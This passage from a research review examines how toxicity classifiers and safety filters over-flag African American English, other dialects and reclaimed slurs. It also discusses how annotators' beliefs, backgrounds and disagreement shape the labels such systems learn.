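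The experiment also doesn't show which answers were right. The best reason to prefer the informed workers' answers is linguistic research, cited by Sap and colleagues, which found that AAE speakers understand many of these phrases as inoffensive. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* goes too far when it treats flagged AAE comments as mislabelled on the grounds that informed annotators don't mark them as abusive. Informed workers still answered "yes" for about a third of the AAE tweets.

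Information about the speaker could also make labels worse. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) warn in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* that it can trigger annotators' prejudices. This worry is realistic, since *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) links harsher ratings of AAE to annotators' racist beliefs.

### How researchers guess the dialect

Twitter doesn't record users' dialects, so both 2019 studies inferred them with a model that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor published in 2016. Blodgett and colleagues matched tweets with location data to census figures for the surrounding neighbourhood and found which words were associated with each ethnic group. The model uses those words to estimate how much of a tweet's language is typical of each group. Sap and colleagues counted a tweet as African American English if the model gave that dialect a probability above 80%,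 and Davidson and colleagues applied a similar threshold to the average across each user's tweets.

The estimate is a poor guide to race. Many African Americans don't write in AAE, or do so only sometimes, and some people who aren't African American use it. Among tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, the estimated probability of AAE correlated at only 0.21 with the author being African American.

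There is also a risk of circularity, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. The dialect model identifies AAE by its vocabulary. If swear words are among the words that distinguish tweets from Black neighbourhoods in its training data, the tweets it scores as most likely to be AAE will contain more swearing than AAE usually does. A toxicity classifier will flag more of them, and the dialect gap will look larger than it is.

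Sorting tweets by their authors' self-reported race avoids relying on estimated dialect. When Sap and colleagues applied the 2017 classifier to tweets from the survey participants (374 African American and 3,184 White), the average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for White authors. The ratio was 1.5, compared with 2.1 when they sorted tweets by estimated dialect. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with a more capable language model trained on the 2018 data. The model flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of tweets by White authors.

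So the disparity remains without the dialect model. The ratio may be smaller because the model had exaggerated the gap, or only because the African American participants wrote many of their tweets in standard English. More importantly, these comparisons don't settle whether harmless speech was labelled as toxic, because the two groups may have written about different things and sworn at different rates.

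### Swearing, spelling and grammar

Davidson and colleagues made a first attempt to separate the effect of word choice from that of dialect by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. One such word was a form of the n-word that many African Americans use casually. The classifier trained on the 2017 data labelled 58% of the AAE tweets with this word as hate speech and 42% as offensive, compared with 65% and 35% of the white-aligned tweets. Nearly every tweet with the word got one of the two labels, whatever its dialect.

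The word must also explain some of the overall gap, but not much. It appeared in 2.25% of AAE tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 2.1 percentage points, while the gap in tweets that this classifier labelled hateful or offensive was about 14 points. A common sexist insult, which the researchers also tested, could account for a little over one more point. Sap and colleagues similarly found that removing any single word from their data left almost all the correlations intact. The exception was the already weak correlation between AAE and "hateful", which fell from 0.141 to 0.047 without the n-word forms.

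Many words together could still affect the labels in a way that one or two can't. In the 2018 data, Zhou and colleagues found that general swear words had a correlation of 0.67 with toxic labels, compared with 0.41 for estimated AAE. Their classifier wrongly flagged 65% of the non-toxic tweets that contained such words.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested the effect of swear words by replacing them with milder words of similar meaning in about 6,000 AAE tweets. A classifier trained on the 2017 data labelled 98.6% of the original tweets offensive or hateful, compared with 66.0% of the edited versions. With the 2018 data, the share labelled abusive or hateful fell from 95.7% to 56.5%. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the work and broadly confirmed the effect,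 but found that its size depended on how they chose the replacement words.

Dialect may not explain everything the classifiers still flagged after the edits. In a sample of 50 edited tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning, and some of the originals were insults in any wording. The study also had no comparison group of standard English tweets with the same edits, so we don't know how many of those the classifiers would have flagged.

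Harris and colleagues also looked at grammar, such as the habitual "be" in "he be working out", which marks something a person does regularly. The 2017 classifier labelled 28.5% of all the AAE tweets offensive. For each of four kinds of AAE grammar, it labelled between 25% and 29% of the tweets containing it offensive, so none of them noticeably raised the rate. But all the tweets were already in AAE, so the test doesn't show how the classifier would label a standard English sentence if only its grammar were changed to AAE.

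Nonstandard spelling can raise a sentence's toxicity score even when the sentence contains no swearing. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, scored "I can't forget you" and "Cant fuhgit you" with several tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose from 0.04 for the first spelling to 0.24 for the second with Google's Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer. It rose from 0.03 to 0.76 with the open-source tool Detoxify, and from 0.02 to 0.53 with a version of Detoxify designed to be less biased.

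Beyond that single hand-picked pair, Resende and colleagues counted expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech in tweets, YouTube captions and transcribed interviews, controlling for parts of speech and categories of vocabulary. Texts with more AAE expressions generally got worse scores. The effect was weaker in the interviews than online, which suggests that some of what the Twitter studies measured comes from how people write on Twitter.

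Swearing therefore accounts for a large part of the gap, and spelling and vocabulary for some of the rest. Whether the part due to swearing counts as bias depends on what the label is for. If a platform bans profanity, flagging it is correct, though the rule affects AAE speakers more. If the label is meant to indicate harm, the same flags are often mistakes. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", but Sap and colleagues found that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. A study that subtracted the effect of profanity from the gap would subtract this error too.

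Zhou and colleagues tried to estimate how many labels were wrong in this way. They used GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate AAE tweets into white-aligned English. Of 8,260 AAE tweets with toxic labels, 954 (12%) had translations that a classifier judged harmless. Three of the researchers checked 50 of these and, on average, judged that 84% deserved a non-toxic label. This suggests that at least a tenth of the toxic labels on AAE tweets were wrong. The figure is rough because the classifier was trained on the same biased labels and GPT-3 sometimes dropped a swear word that did carry some hostility.

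### Three filters and five dialects

Researchers can also translate standard English into several dialects to test the same content in each. Kim, Choi and Kim (August 2026) did this in *Not Safe for All* for filters that screen requests to image generators. They started with 2,216 harmful prompts from a safety benchmark and 2,400 harmless ones based on photo captions, all in standard American English. The language model GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in AAE, Chicano English, Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English, which gave 23,080 dialect prompts.

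They tested three filters that screen the text of a prompt. NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier. LatentGuard compares the prompt with a list of harmful concepts. OpenAI's moderation tool lets developers check text for many kinds of harm.

| | NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | LatentGuard: harmless prompts flagged | OpenAI: harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
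| AAE | 32.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T scored a request for a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in AAE. Overall, it flagged harmless AAE prompts twice as often as standard ones, and harmless Chicano English prompts almost three times as often, but it flagged Jamaican English half as often as standard English. The effect depends on both the filter and the dialect, so a single "dialect penalty", as Kim and colleagues call it, doesn't describe it well.

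The OpenAI tool hardly ever flagged harmless prompts in any dialect, but it missed slightly more harmful prompts in most dialects than in standard English. Its detection rate was 3.1 percentage points lower for AAE and 4.6 points lower for Jamaican English. These differences are small compared with the 70% of harmful prompts that it missed in standard English.

LatentGuard flagged more of the harmless prompts in AAE (8.1%) than in standard English (3.8%). It also flagged more of the harmful prompts in AAE (52.4%) than in standard English (37.3%). Kim and colleagues describe the second difference as over-flagging, but only the first is, because a filter should flag harmful prompts.

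Filters might react to any unfamiliar text, not just dialect. To check, Kim and colleagues added random typos to each standard prompt until it was as far from the original as the dialect version was. They measured distance between the texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent meaning.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters are reacting to dialect and not to unfamiliar text in general. Their data support this strongly for NSFW-T but only partly for the others. Typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so unfamiliar text can't explain its increases for AAE and Chicano English. But typos raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate by 3.1 points, most of the 4.3-point increase for AAE, and the typos matched to Jamaican English raised it by more than the dialect did. Typos also reproduced 1.2 points of the OpenAI tool's 3.1-point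 drop for AAE and 2.8 points of its 4.6-point drop for Jamaican English.

The typos change the prompts about as much as the AAE translations do, but in a different way. A misspelling can garble a word that a filter detects. In one harmful prompt, the typos turned "fleshy" into "flesy" and garbled "grotesque", and the NSFW-T score fell from 0.77 to 0.13. The AAE translations contain slang as well as dialect. A harmless prompt about a boy doing a "dynamic jump trick" on a skateboard became one about "a sick jump trick and stuff", and its score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. Such slang might have raised the score in standard English too.

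### Translated dialect and natural dialect

Machine translation solves the main problem of the Twitter studies, because both versions of a prompt describe the same picture. Kim and colleagues checked this by having a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the dialect prompts back into standard English. An automated evaluator judged that 98.5% of the results had the same content as the originals. Agreement was lowest for harmless Chicano English prompts, at 93.2%, but even if the other 6.8% had all changed meaning, they couldn't account for a 28-point increase in false positives.

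They also generated the images without a filter. Two image classifiers gave the images from dialect prompts nearly the same average harm scores as those from standard prompts, with no difference above 1.9 points on either scale. Few studies of safety labels can check harm this directly, although the classifiers used to check it were also automatic.

The translations are less reliable as a sample of how people write. No native speakers wrote or reviewed them, and Kim and colleagues don't claim that they represent any community. Checking them by back-translation can also miss changes. GPT-5.4 turned "exhausted" into "tired as hell" in one AAE prompt, and a translator might well turn it back into "exhausted", which would hide the added swearing. The percentages in the table are therefore evidence that these filters can treat dialect differently, but they aren't estimates of how often real speakers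 are affected.

Artificial African American English (AAE) would exaggerate the effect of the real dialect if it used stereotyped slang, but it could also understate it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites two 2025 studies to support the second view. Its own dataset instead pairs 17,479 natural AAE tweets with standard English translations, and three native speakers checked a sample of 2,000. Six language models rated whether each tweet was positive, negative or neutral, and they gave the two versions different ratings for 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. This is good evidence that current models react to natural AAE, but rating a tweet's mood is different from judging whether it is harmful.

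Recent tests of text moderation on natural dialect are scarce. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still takes its evidence on AAE from studies from 2019 to 2022. *How AI Fails* (2025) describes a test of a toxicity model on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 standard English ones, but it selects them with the 2016 dialect model. The tweets also aren't paired by meaning, so topic and swearing can vary with dialect, as they did in 2019.

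## What happens when a slur is used by the people it was aimed at?

People targeted by a slur sometimes use it among themselves to express solidarity or pride. Linguists call this reclamation. The best-known case is the casual use of the n-word among African Americans. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on the 2017 tweets flagged nearly every tweet containing the word.

The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two forms of reclamation. In pride reclamation, people use the word to show pride in belonging to the group, and it becomes an acceptable name for the group, as "queer" has. In insular reclamation, members use the word with one another as a sign of camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable as a name for the group. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, adopt this scheme and give the n-word and the b-word, a sexist insult, as examples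 of insular reclamation.

"Queer" in a headline is usually harmless no matter who wrote it, but some other reclaimed uses of slurs are harmless only if the speaker belongs to the group and the listeners know it. Datasets of single posts seldom record either fact, so annotators who assume the speaker is an outsider will label friendly speech as hateful.

### Early tests of identity words and slurs

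Filters can wrongly flag even neutral names for groups. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the comments that crowdworkers had labelled toxic but in only 0.5% of all comments. The classifier learned to associate the word with toxicity and gave high scores to harmless sentences containing it. Adding more harmless text with the same words reduced the problem. This remedy works when the labels are right and the data only lack harmless examples, but it helps much less with a reclaimed slur, because annotators may label the new examples toxic too.

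In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white nationalists. Average toxicity ranged from about 17% to 38% across the drag queens' accounts and from about 21% to 29% across the white nationalists'. The ranges overlap, so the common summary that drag queens scored higher is true of only some of them. Dias Oliva and colleagues attribute the high scores partly to "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that LGBTQ people trade to cope with hostility. A white nationalist, meanwhile, can argue for racist policies in polite language that scores low and passes a toxicity filter.

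Account averages mix many kinds of tweet. HateCheck, a test suite that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues published in 2021, isolates the problem better. It has 3,728 short test cases in 29 categories, including 81 harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. Two classifiers based on the language model BERT got 40% and 33% of these right, and Perspective got 28%. (The suite's versions in other languages belong with the evidence on missed harm.)

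### The same text from two authors

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) measured how much the right label depends on who wrote the text. They started with tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles and picked those that seemed to use a slur without malice but that the classifier Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. They removed the slurs to make 109 templates, then filled the blanks with eight different LGBTQ slurs to create a dataset called QueerReclaimLex. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged the resulting texts, with two assigned to each. They judged each text once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur targets (an in-group author) and once assuming the author did not.

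Annotators judged 15.5% of the texts harmful when the author was an in-group member and 82.4% harmful when the author was an outsider. For roughly two-thirds of the texts, the right label therefore depends on whether the author belongs to the group. A filter that uses only the words assigns the same label in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

Suppose an annotator always imagines an outsider and otherwise judges perfectly. This annotator flags 82.4% of the texts by in-group authors, although only 15.5% are harmful. The false-flag rate for in-group authors is therefore at least

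*f* = (82.4 − 15.5) / (100 − 15.5) = 79%,

and for outsiders it is zero. A filter's best guess also depends on who usually writes such texts. If in-group authors write a share *s* of them, the harmful share is 0.155*s* + 0.824(1 − *s*), which drops below half once *s* passes about 48%.

Part of this contrast comes from the annotators' instructions, which listed nine kinds of content as harmful only when an outsider posts them and two as harmful from anyone. The annotators still had to decide which texts fit these categories, but the gap would have been smaller if the definition had ignored the author.

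Dorn and colleagues then tested Detoxify, Perspective and three language models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral). They scored each with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The models did worst on 464 texts whose wording shows that the author belongs to the group the slur targets, for example by saying "us". No model scored above 0.24 on these texts, even when the prompt identified the author's group and included four worked examples.

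GPT-3.5 and Mistral failed in opposite ways. The published recall figures are consistent with only 15 of the 464 texts being harmful, so even a modest number of false alarms makes precision very low. With no information about the author, GPT-3.5 caught 14 of the 15, but its 5% precision means it flagged around 280 texts, including more than half of the harmless ones. Mistral earned the top score of 0.24 by flagging only about 26 texts. It seldom flagged a harmless one, but it missed 10 of the 15 harmful ones.

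Detoxify's results look worse than they should, because the researchers chose tweets it had already scored as toxic. Detoxify and Perspective also made the opposite error. They missed more than half of the texts that annotators judged harmful when assuming an outsider had written them.

### How much do community members agree?

Many researchers expect annotators from the targeted group to supply the right labels. Chance and colleagues tested this with 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (a slur for gay men). About half the posts came from Twitter, and most of the rest came from DynaHate, a dataset of texts people wrote to fool a hate speech classifier. The 21 annotators belonged to the targeted communities, and each judged all 100 posts for one slur. They answered seven questions about each post, including whether the use was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory,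 and whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

*D*ₒ is how often two annotators disagree about the same post, and *D*ₑ is how often they would disagree if someone shuffled all the answers among the posts. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Researchers usually want an alpha of about 0.80.

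| | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Alpha, average of seven questions | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Alpha, reclaimed or not | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Answers in favour of reporting, in-group author | 24% | 29% | 41% |
| Answers in favour of reporting, outsider | 54% | 56% | 56% |

For the n-word, 439 of 600 answers called the use reclaimed, so two answers picked at random would differ about 39% of the time. Two annotators looking at the same post differed about 40% of the time, which corresponds to an alpha of −0.03. Their 60% agreement was therefore no better than chance, and one person's answer about a post did not help predict another's.

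Missing context caused some of the disagreement. One reader took a tweet saying that women "want a lemonade moment so bad" as a reference to Beyoncé's album, while another thought it was nonsense. Annotators also found the reclamation question hard because they often couldn't imagine an in-group member writing the post, which is to be expected if someone made the post up to fool a classifier.

Six or nine people can't show how opinion divides among Black Americans, women or LGBTQ people. Chance and colleagues recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three organisations for people in AI research, and don't claim that the annotators are representative. Different people judged each slur, so the gap between 0.06 and 0.21 may reflect the panels as much as the words. But the study does show that belonging to a community isn't always enough to produce consistent labels. The reporting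 answers can also be compared directly, because the same people judged the same posts under both assumptions. For the n-word, assuming that an outsider wrote the post more than doubled the share of answers in favour of reporting.

A larger dataset gives a similar result for English. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, collected 4,983 posts containing LGBTQ-related terms. For each post, five of their 165 annotators judged whether the term was reclaimed. Agreement (alpha) was 0.16 for English, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.60 for Italian. The annotators included people outside the LGBTQ community, so the low English figure doesn't show how much LGBTQ people disagree. The Italian posts may also have been easier to judge. In the test data, playful respellings of one slur were always reclaimed, while "trans" was reclaimed in 5 of 456 cases.

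Agreement was far higher on QueerReclaimLex than on IYKYK. Its annotators gave the same answer for 83% of texts when they assumed an in-group author and 69.5% when they assumed an outsider, with chance-corrected scores of 0.80 and 0.60. They had a detailed definition of harm, whereas the IYKYK annotators had no training. Dorn and colleagues also removed 88 texts on which annotators gave opposite answers. Some of the disagreement over reclaimed slurs therefore probably comes from how researchers ask the question.

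### Eight systems and the same 300 posts

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), a follow-up to the IYKYK study, reported how eight language-model systems handled the earlier study's posts. Four were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildLlama. The others were moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's LlamaGuard 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. None is close to the strongest models of late 2026, but platforms may still use older and smaller models to save money.

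Chance and Chang took the annotators' majority vote on the reclamation question as the right answer. They merged pride and insular uses into "reclaimed" and treated "neither" as "derogatory". To compare each system with the majority, they used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which the two agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. About 59% of the posts had a "reclaimed" majority. A system that called every post reclaimed would therefore be right 59% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

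Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. It was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, for which only Llama 3 scored above zero (0.04). Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation exceeded 59% accuracy, and only when the prompt included definitions. Overall, the moderation systems did no better than the general-purpose models.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. The few posts it passed were all posts the majority had called derogatory. Its developers designed it mainly to judge requests to a chatbot, but Chance and Chang gave it free-standing posts and counted a "harmful request" verdict as "derogatory". The results show what could happen if a platform used WildGuard to moderate its users' posts, though Chance and Chang accept that this doesn't show that WildGuard fails at its intended job.

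LlamaGuard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, nearly always as hate. These errors are harder to justify because its written policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race, and friendly use of a slur within a group doesn't fit that definition. Omni-Moderation erred in both directions, giving many reclaimed posts raised scores for hate and harassment and many derogatory b-word posts a hate score near zero.

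### Adding a rule that permits reclaimed use

ShieldGemma reads a written policy along with the text and returns the probability that the text breaks it. Its hate speech policy names racial slurs as a violation. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, and kept 0.5 as the cut-off for flagging. ShieldGemma's F1 for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

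This improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that never flagged anything would score 0.74. It would classify every reclaimed use correctly and be right about 59% of the posts. A filter can therefore raise its F1 on these posts just by flagging less. ShieldGemma's scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the added rule also made it more likely to miss real abuse.

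Chance and Chang conclude that the rule made ShieldGemma more lenient without making it better at telling the two uses apart. Scores fell more for reclaimed posts overall, which seems to contradict this, but the difference partly reflects the mix of slurs. For the n-word, which annotators mostly called reclaimed, scores fell by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, which they mostly did not call reclaimed, scores fell by 0.02 for reclaimed posts and 0.05 for derogatory ones, the opposite of what better judgement would produce. Any appreciable improvement in ShieldGemma's judgement can only have been for the f-word.

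The researchers wrote a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" for the systems that could return either label on request. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and WildLlama. The models' explanations began to repeat the wording of the definitions whichever label they gave, so an explanation that cites the right criteria is poor evidence that a model has applied them.

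The longer prompt also told the models to assume that each post's author belonged to the group, as the IYKYK annotators had done when they answered the reclamation question. Without that instruction in the basic prompt, a model that called an n-word post derogatory may have been judging it sensibly as an outsider's post, and the audit would have counted the answer as an error. Some of the gains that Chance and Chang credit to the definitions may come from this assumption, and an experiment that added only the assumption would separate the two effects.

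Real platforms would need a way to learn whether an author belongs to the group a slur targets. Ferrando and colleagues ran a competition in which teams detected reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish, with and without the authors' profile biographies. Adding the biographies lowered the score in 15 of 24 comparisons, and the largest gain was about 0.03. Many biographies contained phrases like "Music lover" or "Madrid", which reveal nothing relevant. One entry, *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026), used a language model to estimate from the post and biography how likely each author was to be LGBTQ, and trained a second model on the estimates. This system performed about as well as a standard BERT classifier that didn't use them.

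Better guesses about authors' identities might help more, but a platform that makes them compiles a record of its users' likely sexuality or race. Chance and colleagues oppose such predictions because they would support surveillance.

### Can a majority vote be the standard?

The audit's main result depends on labels from people who often disagreed. A vote can still be reliable when individual answers are not, because unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula from test theory gives a rough estimate of the reliability of the pooled judgement of *k* annotators:

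reliability = *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α).

Based on the alphas for "reclaimed or not", the panel's reliability is about 0.7 for the b-word, 0.4 for the f-word and zero for the n-word. A second panel of nine similar people would probably give similar verdicts on the b-word posts, but a second panel of six might give quite different verdicts on the n-word posts.

The systems' agreement with the majority was also highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. Chance and Chang read this as a sign that the systems serve Black users worst. They may be right, but kappa would be near zero for the n-word even if the systems were excellent, because the labels for that word contain almost no consistent judgement to match. They acknowledge that their standard is a majority vote and that people find the task difficult, but they still treat the n-word result as a disparity between communities.

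Other evidence for over-flagging is stronger. WildGuard flagged almost every post, so it must have flagged nearly all the reclaimed ones, whichever posts those are. In the IYKYK study, Perspective never gave an n-word post an identity-attack score below 0.40. On average, its scores differed by 0.14 from the share of annotators who would report the post if they assumed the author was an outsider, and by 0.42 from the share who would report it if they assumed an in-group author. This comparison uses the full split of opinion instead of the majority view, but it assumes that Perspective's scores can be read as the probability that a post would be reported.

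The vote also differs slightly from the judgment a moderator has to make. Some posts were neither reclaimed nor derogatory, such as those that used the b-word for an actual dog or the f-word for a cigarette, but the audit's scheme counts "neither" as derogatory. Reclaimed uses can also be hurtful. Annotators called the n-word derogatory 276 times but chose "neither" only 161 times, so at least 115 of their 600 answers described a use as both reclaimed and derogatory. Some of this overlap arose because annotators answered the two questions under different assumptions about the post's author, but members of a group can also use its slurs to insult one another.

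A majority vote is a reasonable standard for posts on which annotators largely agree, as long as the question specifies the author. The IYKYK annotators agreed unanimously on whether the use was reclaimed for only 11% to 13% of posts, so a test limited to unanimous cases would need far more posts. Where annotators disagree more, researchers can compare a system's output with the share of annotators who would report the post, separately for in-group authors and outsiders. They would still have to decide who counts as in-group. One trans annotator, for example, told Chance and colleagues that the f-word belonged more to cisgender gay men.

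## Whose judgement does the label record, and would other annotators fix it?

Annotators disagree about ordinary rudeness, chatbot answers and computer-generated images as well as reclaimed slurs, and part of the disagreement is associated with their politics, beliefs and backgrounds. The annotators a developer hires therefore help decide which texts count as harmful.

### Annotators' beliefs and their ratings

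*Annotators with Attitudes* tested this on two groups of American crowdworkers. In the first group, 641 people rated the same 15 posts: five anti-Black statements, five AAE posts and five posts with swearing but no slurs. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six ratings per post, two each from white conservatives, white liberals and Black workers. Everyone also answered questions about their attitudes, and those on racist beliefs came from an established psychological scale that measures resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality.

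The table gives correlations from the first group, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. A dash means the study found no significant relationship.

| | Racist beliefs | Conservative politics | Traditional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating anti-Black posts as racist | −0.57 | −0.44 | −0.24 |
| Rating AAE posts as racist | 0.09 | 0.08 (borderline) | – |
| Rating swearing as offensive | – | 0.17 | 0.25 |

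People with more racist beliefs saw less racism in anti-Black posts and slightly more in AAE posts. The study presents these findings as a pair, but the first effect is much larger. Squaring the correlations shows that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the AAE posts. In the second group, whose AAE posts could contain swearing and slurs, conservatives rated AAE as more offensive and more racist. The link between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings narrowly missed statistical significance.

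Part of the large correlation holds almost by definition. One of the anti-Black posts asked "Where is white history month?", and a person who shares that resentment is unlikely to call the post racist. The problem is still real, because such a person would also leave the post unflagged in a paid labelling job.

Annotators' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black workers rated the anti-Black posts a little more offensive than white workers did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5). For the AAE posts, *Annotators with Attitudes* predicted that white workers would be harsher but found no significant difference. Only 13% of the first group were Black and the five AAE posts contained no swearing, so the study could have missed a difference. Still, the result counts against the assumption that Black annotators would fix the over-flagging of AAE.

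### Chatbot conversations, images and countries

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per item than usual. They had 123 Americans of varied age, gender and ethnicity each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and then dropped 19 raters for careless work. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label.

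The crowd's majority and the experts disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. Replacing these experts with a majority vote of a diverse crowd would have made the labels much more lenient.

With images, by contrast, raters trained in safety policy missed many biased or stereotyped examples that a more diverse group of raters caught. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) showed 1,000 generated images with their prompts to 637 raters in 30 equal-sized groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and compared their judgements with those the trained raters had already made.

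The differences between groups were modest. A Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a White rater, where 50% would mean no difference, and a woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher score than a man. When raters judged how harmful *other people* would find the image, the figures fell to 53% and 52%. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that panels of everyone else would probably pass. The share may be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers favoured images on which the policy raters had split.

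Comparisons between countries are harder to find. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, screened 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that recorded raters' demographics and where they came from. They sorted countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. In six of the eight datasets, knowing a rater's zone improved predictions of their ratings even after allowing for demographics. The improvement was small. Adding the zone removed about 5% of the variation between raters on average.

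They also counted items that one of four broad cultural blocs would probably call unsafe and the others safe. One was a post that called the Catholic Church disgusting and asked when it would "wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular bloc that values self-expression objected, but all five from a more traditional bloc did. About 10% of items in most of the datasets met this test, and about 3% overall met a stricter version.

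The lower figure is safer to rely on because the looser test accepts as few as three raters per bloc. Two blocs of three would pass it by chance about 22% of the time if every rater were equally likely to answer "safe" or "unsafe". With more raters, chance affects only items on which opinion is almost evenly split. But the test ignores items that only one bloc considers safe, so it doesn't measure over-flagging.

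### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind the DICES ratings. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules linking features of a conversation, such as a false claim by the user, to that rater's "unsafe" labels. They then compared these rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

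Some raters mistakenly marked conversations as unsafe because the *user* said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't say what to do in those cases. Some groups also seemed to want different things from a chatbot. Raters with college degrees tended to call a reply unsafe when it suggested tea for a cough, which could be taken as medical advice, while raters with less education accepted it.

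Better training would fix the misreading, and clearer instructions would settle the question about changing the subject. But a developer would still have to decide whose view of the tea should prevail. The meaning of "label bias" depends on the answer, and researchers hold three main positions.

### Is there a true label?

The traditional position is that a text is either harmful or not, and when annotators disagree, some of them are wrong. There is a good argument for this. If four out of five annotators fail to recognise a post as a coded threat, we want to say that they missed something, which is hard to say unless there was a fact to miss. Plenty of disagreement also turns out to be error. In pilot work for *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) found that crowdworkers were labelling many pornographic tweets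 as hateful, and rewrote the instructions.

On this position *Y*∗ is a fact about the text, and the earlier definition of label bias stands unchanged.

Some disagreement remains even after careful work. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research on a different language task in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, so it wasn't just noise. Expertise doesn't always remove disagreement either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that experts disagreed when rating the safety of mental health chatbots, and attributes this to their different clinical philosophies. One of those philosophies may be right, as someone who believes in true labels could argue, but that doesn't help anyone who has to label the data now.

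A second position gives authority to the people a text targets. They often know things that outsiders don't, such as what a phrase means within their community or what usually follows a certain kind of threat. They also suffer the consequences. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes an argument from 2023 that a majority vote may be systematically wrong when the targeted group is a minority of the annotators. On this position, a label is biased if it departs from the targeted group's judgement, even if every outsider agrees with the label. That judgement takes the place of *Y*∗ in the equations.

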